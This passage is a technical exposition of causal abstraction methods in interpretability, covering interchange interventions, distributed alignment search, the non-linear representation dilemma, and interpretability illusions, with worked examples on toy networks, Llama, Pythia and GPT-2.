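Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if exactly one does. The high-level model is the obvious algorithm:

- *Y*₁ := whether the first two shapes are equal
- *Y*₂ := whether the last two shapes are equal
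- *Z* := whether *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are equal

They built a network by hand to carry this out. It receives each shape as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. The first hidden layer has four neurons for each pair of shapes. They hold the differences between the two shapes' numbers, taken in both directions, with ReLU removing the negative ones. The four activations therefore add up to the distance between the shapes, which is zero if the shapes are equal. If *p* is this distance for the first pair and *q* for the second, the later layers compute

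*o* := max(0, |*p* − *q*| − (1 − ε)(*p* + *q*))

where ε is a small positive number. A second output is always 0, and the larger output determines the answer.

If only the first pair matches, *p* is 0 and *o* equals ε*q*, which is positive. If both pairs match, *o* is 0. It is also 0 if neither matches, because the distances between different shapes are similar (1.30, 1.58 and 1.62), so any two differ by much less than their sum. Geiger and colleagues label this output "True", but it is positive only when the right answer is False. The labels should be swapped, with a tie counting as True.

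The alignment matches the first four neurons of the first hidden layer with *Y*₁ and the other four with *Y*₂. The neurons of the next layer have no counterpart in the algorithm.

For one swap, let ε be 0.1 and take these inputs:

- base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square
- source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle

On the base, the first four activations are 0 and the other four are 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123. So *p* is 0, *q* is 1.617 and *o* is 0.16, and the network returns False. On the source, the last two shapes are equal, so the neurons for *Y*₂ are all 0. Copying these zeros into the base run makes *o* equal to 0, and the network returns True. In the algorithm, the base gives *Y*₁ = True and *Y*₂ = False. Copying *Y*₂ = True from the source makes *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ equal, so the algorithm also returns True.

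There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping one variable gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks every combination, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The first four neurons depend only on the first pair of shapes and the other four only on the second, so every swap produces activations that also occur in a normal run. The swap above, for example, gives the activations for pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Any network that keeps the pairs separate in this way and answers all 81 inputs correctly will pass every swap.

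### Learning where a variable is

A network trained on the same task mixes all its inputs in every neuron, and its weights don't reveal whether it uses the algorithm. The variables *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ may still be present in rotated coordinates, as in the earlier example of two bits spread over two neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such coordinates by training:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record one layer's activations for each.
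2. Multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix to express them in new coordinates.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level model, and measure how much probability the network gives to the predicted output.
6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to increase this probability, without changing the network's weights.

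After repeating these steps for many pairs of inputs, the researcher measures accuracy on new pairs. The researcher also has to repeat the search for different layers and values of *k*, because nobody knows in advance where a variable is or how many dimensions it occupies.

If the columns of a matrix *R* are the *k* directions to swap, steps 2 to 4 insert the activations

*h* = *h*_base + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*_source − *R*ᵀ*h*_base)

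In the two-bit example, the base (0, 1) gives the activations (0.34, 0.94) and the source (1, 1) gives (1.28, 0.60). The first bit lies along the direction (0.94, −0.34). Its coordinate is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the swap adds this vector once to the base activations and gives (1.28, 0.60). The network then returns 1, the correct output, whereas copying a single neuron failed.

DAS works well on trained hierarchical equality networks. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, trained small networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and measured an average accuracy of 99.7% for DAS over ten random seeds. They scored swaps that change the high-level variable separately from swaps that leave it the same. This is useful because a swap that does nothing passes every test in which the variable stays the same.

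Using a rotation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that each concept corresponds to a direction, or a small set of directions, in activation space. Geiger and colleagues worry that this hypothesis is too restrictive, and cite features in simple recurrent networks that no rotation can isolate. Their theory therefore allows any invertible map.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers were changing activations long before they had this theory, and their terms vary. "Activation patching" usually means an interchange intervention, but some papers use it for almost any change to activations. Geiger and colleagues show that three common techniques each test a very simple high-level model:

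| Technique | Change to the activations | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copy them from a run on another input | A chain from the input through one intermediate variable to the output |
| Ablation | Replace them with zeros, averages or noise | An input and an on/off switch that both affect the output |
| Steering | Usually add a fixed vector | Any model with a variable that the vector should change |

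Patching can show that a group of activations carries the whole effect of changing the input. This is always true of a cut, a set of activations that every path from input to output passes through, whatever the network computes, so the result is informative only for smaller groups. Ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how, because the high-level model has an on/off variable for the concept but none for its value.

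Steering can push activations to values that no input produces. It may even work on activations whose values are the same for every input, where an interchange intervention could never have an effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a successful swap test implies some ability to control the network, but being able to control it doesn't show how it normally works.

Causal scrubbing, a related method, replaces activations throughout the network. It takes the replacements from random inputs for connections that the high-level model leaves out, and from inputs that give the high-level variable the same value as the base input for connections that it includes. If the high-level model is correct, these replacements should never change the network's performance, so the method doesn't test whether changing the variable changes the output in the right way.

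### What hybridization lacks

Besserve and colleagues used interchange interventions on image generators to create hybrid images. The base and source were latent inputs, and the swapped variables were groups of channels. Geiger and colleagues list this study under steering, but by their own definition it belongs under interchange interventions, because every inserted value comes from a normal run.

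Besserve described this work in 2024 as an approximate causal abstraction. In his talk, he grouped neurons but gave no rule for translating their activations into high-level values and no mechanisms that compute the picture from those values. Merging neurons into larger variables is always exact if none of their values are merged, so there is no approximation error to measure. More importantly, a high-level model without mechanisms doesn't predict what a hybrid should look like, so Besserve and colleagues could judge whether a hybrid looked good but not whether it matched a prediction.

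For the face generator whose three groups matched background, face and hair, one could easily add a prediction that swapping the hair group gives the first picture the second person's hair colour and changes nothing else. A classifier could identify the hair colour and other properties in both original pictures and the hybrid, and the share of correct predictions would be an interchange intervention accuracy. A prediction is much harder to specify for the DCGAN, because one of its groups combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head.

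Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the accuracy score uses only the outputs a high-level model predicts, not the algorithm inside it. They therefore ask researchers to state the possible answers and how a swap should affect them. In one example, a multiple-choice question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second option, C, is correct. If the source question's fourth option is correct, swapping the variable that represents the correct answer's position should change the network's answer from C to A.

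One variant of DAS trains the swapped directions using the network's own answer to the source question as the target. This matters when the network makes mistakes, because a high-level model that always solves the task does not accurately describe a network that sometimes fails. In a test on science questions, Gemma-2-2B, a language model that answered about 80% of the training questions correctly, gave the same answer after a swap as it had given to the source question in 94.8% of test pairs. When that answer had been wrong, it did so in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers.

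### How Llama adds months

A language model might answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around a circle of twelve months, or by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The circle seems plausible because language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as ordinary sums.

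They first used DAS at the last token of the question to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, if the source is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April", swapping the starting month should give December. Just before the MLP in layer 18 (the part of the layer that processes each token position separately), accuracy was above 95% for both inputs to the addition (the starting month and the number of months). Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while accuracy for the answer rose to 100%. The other tasks followed the same pattern, which suggests that this layer combines the two inputs in all of them.

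Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks to find out what the network computes. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February if the network represents the answer as 14 at this point. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they did so about as often as the network answers correctly without intervention.

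Swaps in the other direction, from month questions into sums, are more revealing. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations this way, month questions with the same answer but different totals made the network output different numbers. On a circle of twelve months, totals such as 3 and 15 would be the same point, since both stand for March. The network gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and never output a month. Even for month questions the network had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the swap produced the right total in 63% of cases.

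These results are strong evidence against the circle of months at layer 18. A separate search at the last token also found no circular structure in the answer until layers 22 to 25. The account is incomplete, since many swaps didn't give the predicted total.

Feucht and colleagues also found that the network represents the total on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each circle encodes the remainder when the total is divided by that circle's period. For 14, the remainders are 0, 4 and 4. They learned directions for these circles only from ordinary sums, but could also use them to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal, so it is weaker evidence than the swaps. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. These neurons form separate clusters for the different periods.

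The addition method people learn at school uses a different intermediate variable, the carry. In a benchmark that Muratore and Mathis use, DAS reached only 65% accuracy for the carry in two-digit addition at the best layer of the same Llama model, compared with 26% for a random set of directions. This low score would make sense if the network adds with circles instead of carrying digits, though the two studies used different prompts and tests.

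### Faster ways to find a variable

DAS must train a separate rotation for every layer and number of dimensions tested, which can take hours. Chang and colleagues speed up the search by comparing the effects of swaps. For each high-level variable, they record how swapping it changes the high-level model's output over many pairs of inputs. They do the same for each candidate location in the network, such as a neuron or a whole layer. If swapping a variable has similar effects to swapping a location, the two probably correspond.

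The method matches them using optimal transport, which moves weight from one collection of points to another while minimizing the total of weight times distance. Here, the distance between a variable and a location is larger when their effects differ more. Each variable is then assigned a set of weighted locations. The method uses a second set of input pairs to choose how many of these locations to use and how strongly to change them, and a third set to measure accuracy.

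In large networks, the method first selects a layer and then searches within it, often along principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. It can also leave this last step to DAS. The table gives the average accuracy and the total running time:

| Task | DAS everywhere | Optimal transport only | Optimal transport, then DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 99.7%, 184 s | 99.3%, 4 s | – |
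| Four-digit binary addition | 99.1%, 55 s | 93.6%, 20 s | 99.1%, 15 s |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 89.6%, 510 min | 86.1%, 68 min | 87.5%, 25 min |

The binary addition network was a small recurrent network that read the digits from right to left, and its high-level variables were the carries. Unlike Llama, it seems to represent these variables, since DAS located them almost perfectly.

The averages for multiple choice combine two variables. Optimal transport alone reached 76% for the position of the right answer, while DAS reached 92%. Optimal transport did better for the letter of the answer, with 96% against 87% for DAS.

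Optimal transport alone also doesn't always perform a true interchange. It changes each neuron by the difference between its source and base values, multiplied by a weight and an overall strength. Unless the weight times the strength is exactly 1, the neuron gets a value it had in neither run. The test may then use activations that no input produces, which copying was supposed to avoid. The combined method doesn't have this problem, because DAS makes the final swap.

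### How certain is an accuracy score?

A network with thousands of possible inputs has too many possible swaps to check them all, so researchers report the accuracy on a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats this as statistical estimation of the average score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions.

If the number of swaps *n* is fixed in advance, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true accuracy is within √(3.69/(2*n*)) of the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 swaps, this margin is 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are valid at every sample size at once. The simplest kind gives a margin of 4.6 points after 5,000 swaps, compared with 1.9 for a sample size fixed in advance. A more refined kind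 takes account of how much the scores vary, and in the experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples to confirm the same claim.

The first experiment used a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The simpler models were compressed versions that kept some of the 512 neurons in one hidden layer, so this tests the statistics but doesn't provide a readable algorithm. Each swap copied a random selection of the remaining neurons from another image. For the version that kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most, the results depended heavily on the size of the swap:

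| Chance of swapping each neuron | Measured accuracy | Samples needed to confirm at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 64 |
| 50% | 68.9% | Not confirmed |

With larger swaps, none of the compressed networks came close to 90%. A paper could therefore correctly report either 99% or 69% for the same simplified model.

Asiaee also examined sets of attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately) in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Copying the activations of three heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one restored 96% of the normal preference for the right name, on average. Copying 13 heads restored 97%. With 2,000 samples, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, so the extra ten heads made little difference.

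A researcher can also look for failures by sampling more of the swaps that seem likely to go wrong, then weighting the results so that the average stays correct. This finds failures faster, but it can take more samples to confirm a high score. In one case, the number needed rose from 64 to 131.

Asiaee stresses that these methods make an estimate more reliable but do not show that the high-level model describes the network's causal structure. A precise score can still come from directions that affect the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

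### Learning the high-level model

All the tests described so far require someone to propose a high-level model or at least its predictions. This is difficult when nobody knows how to solve the task, as with a network that predicts how proteins fold.

Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2024), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, learn a simpler model from simulations. The user chooses the outcome to explain, and the method learns which combinations of low-level changes affect it. In an example Besserve presents, random forces push a ball between two valleys, and the outcome is the ball's final position. The method identifies the period when a push affects where the ball ends up. The method could be useful for image generators, with a property of the picture as the outcome, but the user must choose the outcome in advance, and the example is a simple physical system.

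*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) doesn't require a chosen outcome. It assumes that low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Some neurons determine each factor, which then affects neurons in later layers. The paper proves that a model containing only the factors correctly describes the effects of setting individual neurons.

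Finding the factors from data requires a further assumption that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds into no other factor, and at least one that no other factor influences. Saulus and colleagues call these neurons anchors. Other neurons can belong to several factors, so this is weaker than assuming that every factor has its own set of neurons. With anchors, the connections between neurons uniquely determine the connections to the factors, apart from the order of the factors. The factors' values are still known only up to a change of scale or a more complicated relabelling, depending on the mechanisms.

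On artificial data with known factors, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83 when the mechanisms into or out of the factors were linear. It was 0.63 when neither set of mechanisms was linear, although a measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and learned three factors from the 96 hidden neurons of each. Such a network might check divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on the non-linear measure, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7. The networks may handle divisibility by 3 with another method, perhaps one that works only for numbers up to a million.

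Saulus and colleagues had to choose the number of factors themselves, and they leave experiments that intervene on the learned factors for future work. The result for divisibility by 2 therefore doesn't show whether the network uses this factor, just as the overlap between a channel and the trees in a church picture doesn't show whether the network uses that channel to draw trees. To find out, one could swap the factor between an odd and an even multiple of 3 and see whether the answer changes.

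## How flexible the map between network and model may be

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activations to find a high-level variable, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, called the alignment map, in place of the rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test for causal abstraction is uninformative if the alignment map is unrestricted, because under five assumptions every network that solves a task then matches every algorithm that solves it.

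### Five assumptions

The theorem covers all interchange interventions, including those that swap several variables at once. A perfect match means that the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer after every swap. The assumptions are:

- The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, and of images with a fixed size and whole-number pixel values.
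- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. As described earlier, this almost surely holds for transformers.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some activations make the later layers prefer it to all others, even if no input produces those activations.
- The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which. Each layer must also have at least one neuron left over.
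- The network solves the task.

Reachability can fail in a language model because the model computes scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of activations, so some tokens might never get the highest score. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The last assumption is necessary because an alignment map has no effect on the network when nobody intervenes, so no map can correct wrong answers the network gives in normal runs.

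### How to build a map that always works

A network with only four possible inputs is enough to show the idea of the proof. It takes two bits and computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂":

- *h*₁ := *x*₁
- *h*₂ := *x*₂
- *y* := 1 if *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 1.5, and 0 otherwise

Suppose someone claims that the network first works out whether the two bits differ:

- *D* := 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and 0 otherwise
- *y* := 1 if *x*₁ = 1 and *D* = 0, and 0 otherwise

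This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, but it makes different predictions about swaps. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), the swap changes *D* from 1 to 0, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1.

To make the network's output match the prediction, we can number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and choose an alignment map that sends the activations for input *k* to the coordinates (*k*, *k*). The first coordinate can now represent *D*, since inputs 1 and 4 have *D* = 0 and inputs 2 and 3 have *D* = 1. Swapping this coordinate in the example gives (1, 3), with the 1 from the source and the 3 from the base. No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. If we choose *h* = (5, 5), the network returns 1, as predicted.

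The algorithm predicts 1 for three of the 12 mixed pairs of this kind and 0 for the other nine. We can assign the three to (5, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 7), and the nine to (−1, −1) through (−9, −9). The network then passes every swap, although it never computes whether the bits differ.

A linear map can't do this, because it always turns equal differences between source and base activations into equal changes. The source activations minus the base activations are (−1, 0) in the swap above, and also when the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). But in the first case *h*₁ + *h*₂ has to rise from 1 to more than 1.5, while in the second the algorithm predicts 0, so the sum has to fall from 2 to 1.5 or less.

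The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Each new coordinate contains a real number that identifies the whole input, which is possible because the inputs are countable. The leftover coordinate in each layer is never swapped, so it still identifies the base input. Together, the coordinates determine the algorithm's answer after any swap. The map then sends each mixed combination to unused activations that produce this answer. There are always enough unused activations, because if some activations make the network score one answer clearly above the rest, so do all activations close enough to them.

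The alignment map is therefore a lookup table for the algorithm's predictions. The network contributes only a separate state for each input and a way to produce each answer. With a million inputs and one variable, the table needs almost a trillion entries to cover every ordered pair of different inputs. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Requiring the map to be smooth would not prevent it when the number of inputs is finite, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

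### High scores for untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using reversible residual networks (RevNets). Each RevNet layer adds a learned function of one half of its input to the other half. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so the map is always invertible. More layers or wider ones let the map represent more complicated functions.

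One test used the hierarchical equality task, with lists of four random numbers instead of shapes. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of questions correctly. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy for the two equalities was substantially lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher would normally conclude that the network has already combined the equalities by that layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, however, accuracy was close to perfect in all three of the network's hidden layers.

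The most complex maps also scored over 80% on the first layer of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. Guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

One proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map. It copies the first list of numbers into a variable, then computes the answer in a single step. After a swap, the network should compare the source's first list with the base's second list. The theorem says a suitable map exists if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason it wasn't found. The network didn't seem to lose information, since 1.28 million random inputs all gave different activations. The same was true for nine other random seeds.

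The more likely reason is that the RevNet was too small. It could memorize 1,000 swaps, getting over 99% of them right when trained on only those. But when it was trained on 1.28 million swaps, it never got more than 55% of those same swaps right.

The network also makes this particular table hard to learn. Among the raw inputs, the closest two that differ in at least one equality are about twice as far apart as the closest two with the same equalities. In the third layer, they are about 45 times as far apart. Inputs with the same equalities have almost merged there, and a map that depends on exactly which numbers were in the first list has to separate them again.

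### Who received the mango?

The same problem appears in language models on the indirect object identification task, which Asiaee used with GPT-2 Small. The model has to name the person who receives something, so if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana".

The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. If the giver is named first, the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. If the giver is named second, as in the example, the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. Replacing this variable's value with its value from an ABAB text should change the answer from Juana to Kristi. Only the two names count as possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

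Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task. With a RevNet as the alignment map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialized models of all four sizes and somewhat lower for the fully trained versions of the two smaller models.

These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't solve the task and so violates the fifth assumption. The four-input example helps explain how this is possible. Only four of its 16 swaps, those where the source and base are the same input, depend on the network's own answers. The map determines the other 12. A network that always answers wrongly could therefore still score 12 out of 16, and with thousands of inputs it could score almost 100%.

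The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A RevNet with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before the first step, so its score can't be used to tell when the model learned the task. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. The score with a linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. It roughly followed the model's own accuracy but was sometimes higher, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

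Finding a good map isn't guaranteed. For a random model with 31 million parameters, the training loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and suddenly dropped afterward, so a researcher who stopped before the drop would have reported a failure. For one of five further training runs of the largest model, the search found no good map even though the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that better training settings would have fixed this.

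### Two algorithms with a known answer

In most experiments nobody knows which algorithm the network uses, so a high score for an unexpected algorithm could be a discovery. Sutter and colleagues removed this doubt by training networks to use a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too.

One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and returns True if either check succeeds. The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and returns True if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they respond differently to swaps.

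Suppose only the middle pair matches in the base, and only the first pair matches in the source. In And-Or, swapping in the source's result for the outer pairs changes the answer to True. In And-Or-And, both checks fail for both inputs, so swapping in the source's results cannot change the answer.

Training fixed in advance which second-layer neurons should represent each variable, and adjusted the weights until swapping those neurons had the right effects. For a network trained to use And-Or-And, a linear map gave a perfect score for that algorithm in the second layer and about 75% for And-Or. For a network trained to use And-Or, the scores were again perfect for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And. With a RevNet as the map, both algorithms scored perfectly or almost perfectly in both networks.

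This is the most convincing experiment in the paper. The linear map distinguished the algorithm the network had been trained to use from the wrong one, but the RevNet did not. Presumably the activations still contain enough detail about the inputs for a flexible map to compute whatever the wrong algorithm needs.

### Testing on new inputs

If the alignment map is a lookup table, it should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. In the main experiment with Pythia, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with different names in the two sets, they could no longer find a working map for the random network with 410 million parameters. For the fully trained network, the RevNet still reached 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well.

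This is good evidence that the earlier success with random networks depended on familiar names. A simple precaution is therefore to test a map on inputs with new content, as well as on new combinations of familiar content.

Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorized the answers, but not one that has learned a general method for finding them. In the hierarchical equality task, the inputs are random numbers, so almost every test input is new, and the score for a random network was still above 80%. The map can't have reached that score by memorizing inputs. It probably learned to compare the lists itself, using the information about them that remains in the random network's activations.

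### Limiting the map

Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned the task rather than because the network represents the property in any usable form. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies:

- measure how much the probe can simply memorize, and take this into account;
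- report accuracy for probes of different complexity;
- prefer probes that give a short description of the data;
- find the property without using labels.

None of them settled the debate, and there is likewise no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated alignment map. Testing the map on a random network still helps. If it scores as well there as on the trained network, its score is not evidence of what training produced. The eight-layer RevNet fails this check on the task with names, while the linear map does much better. Reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity is also more informative than reporting a single score, because in these experiments training mostly reduced the complexity that a successful map needed.

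The usual solution is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues make this restriction explicit by defining abstraction relative to a chosen class of maps, so that a researcher claims, for instance, that an algorithm describes a network under rotations. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, researchers face the "non-linear representation dilemma", in which a linear map may miss a variable that the network uses and a more flexible map may find one that it doesn't use.

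Some networks learn non-linear features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position, so the vectors for one symbol in different positions lie along a single line. Geiger and colleagues knew of no work showing that a causal variable has a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map to linear functions also doesn't remove every false match.

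Another option is to fix in advance which changes to the network count as setting a high-level variable. The lookup table works because this decision comes last. In the four-input example, "set *D* to 0" means changing the activations to (5, 5) for one base and to (7, 7) for another, because those activations give the predicted answers. If any change with the predicted effect counts as an intervention on *D*, no experiment can refute the algorithm. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) make the related point that verdicts on such methods depend on the definition of causality used. The experiment with And-Or and And-Or-And shows the benefit of deciding first, because its training procedure assigned neurons to each variable before anyone measured a score.

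One could also restrict the algorithms instead of the map. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the high-level variables from linguistic theory, such as the rules for how neighbouring sounds affect each other. This would reduce the number of arbitrary hypotheses, but the theorem applies to sensible algorithms too, so a high score with an unrestricted map would still not show that the network follows the linguistic rule.

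### Does everything implement every computation?

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that a simple definition of running a program is far too easy to satisfy. Under this definition, a physical system runs a program if its successive states correspond to the program's successive states. A rock passes through many slightly different states as it warms in the sun. If we label the first of these with the program's first state, the next with its second, and so on, the rock counts as running the program.

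The labels don't specify what the rock would have done with a different input. David Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter definition. It divides the program's state into components, assigns each component to a separate part of the system, and requires the parts to affect one another as the components do. Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that the theorem brings the problem back in a stronger form, although Sutter and colleagues don't mention the philosophical debate. The lookup table satisfies the causal requirements because every swap has the predicted effect, but it avoids their intended consequence by redefining the parts.

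They hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some invertible change of variables, and they are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient. They suggest that the theorem is good news, since its proof provides a recipe for controlling a network through the algorithm's concepts, one variable at a time. On a common view of causal explanation, a good explanation should provide this kind of control.

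The four-input example makes this reading hard to accept. The recipe controls the output only because whoever built the table already knew which activations lead to which answer, and they could have set the output directly without mentioning *D*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognize that many people will resist their view, and they give an example that invites this. In their example, a circuit performs the hierarchical equality task on four bits by computing the answer directly from all four. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. The usual two-step algorithm instead checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results.

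A change of variables turns the circuit into that algorithm. The second pair matches exactly when the circuit's answer agrees with its unused result, so we can define "the second pair matches" as that agreement. Setting "the first pair matches" to True then requires fixing the circuit's unused result at True and replacing the rule for its answer with one that checks only the second pair. By their definition, the circuit implements the two-step algorithm.

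They trace the remaining doubt to another purpose of explanation, predicting behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If the child really compares the pictures within each pair first and then compares the pairs, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the two-step explanation was wrong or at least too general, however well it fitted the original pictures.

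Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that the choice of map matters for predicting how a network will behave on new inputs. A variable is useful for prediction only if the network itself sets it correctly for those inputs, and there is no reason to expect this of an artificial variable from a lookup table. They see this requirement as a possible justification for linear maps, because later layers can easily use information stored linearly. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

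## Interventions that work but misdescribe the network

Restricting the alignment map to linear functions rules out the lookup tables that the triviality theorem relies on, but swaps made with a linear map can still produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. Typically, the swap takes its signal from one direction in the activations and changes the output through another, although the network itself never connects the two. Several different algorithms can also pass the same tests on a single network.

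### Two useless directions that work together

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" that combines two directions in a layer's activations. One, called the disconnected direction, varies across inputs but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The other, called the dormant direction, could change the output but has about the same value on all inputs.

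Suppose the horizontal coordinate of a plane is disconnected and the vertical one is dormant. Inputs of type A have activation (−1, 0) and inputs of type B have (1, 0). Later layers add the vertical coordinate to their score for the answer "B", but it is always 0 in normal runs, so adding it has no effect.

Take an A input as the base and a B input as the source. Swapping the horizontal coordinate doesn't change the score for "B" because no later layer reads that coordinate, and swapping the vertical one doesn't change it because both inputs have the value 0 there. Swapping both gives (1, 0), which also leaves the score unchanged. But along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the base has the value −0.71 and the source has 0.71. Swapping this value adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1), so the score rises by 1. With the inputs reversed, the result is (0, −1) and the score falls by 1.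 The diagonal therefore appears to store the input type.

For a direction at an angle θ to the horizontal, the vertical shift is sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that an equal mixture has the strongest effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that produce the desired effect when swapped, so it can easily find such a mixture.

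They also give a complete toy network with one input:

- *h*₁ := *x*
- *h*₂ := 0
- *h*₃ := *x*
- *y* := 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output always equals the input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the possible swaps give:

| Direction swapped | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

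The last two rows have the same output, although only *h*₃ carries the input to the output in a normal run.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Transformers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so changing the hidden activations along at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task of naming the person who receives something. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little.

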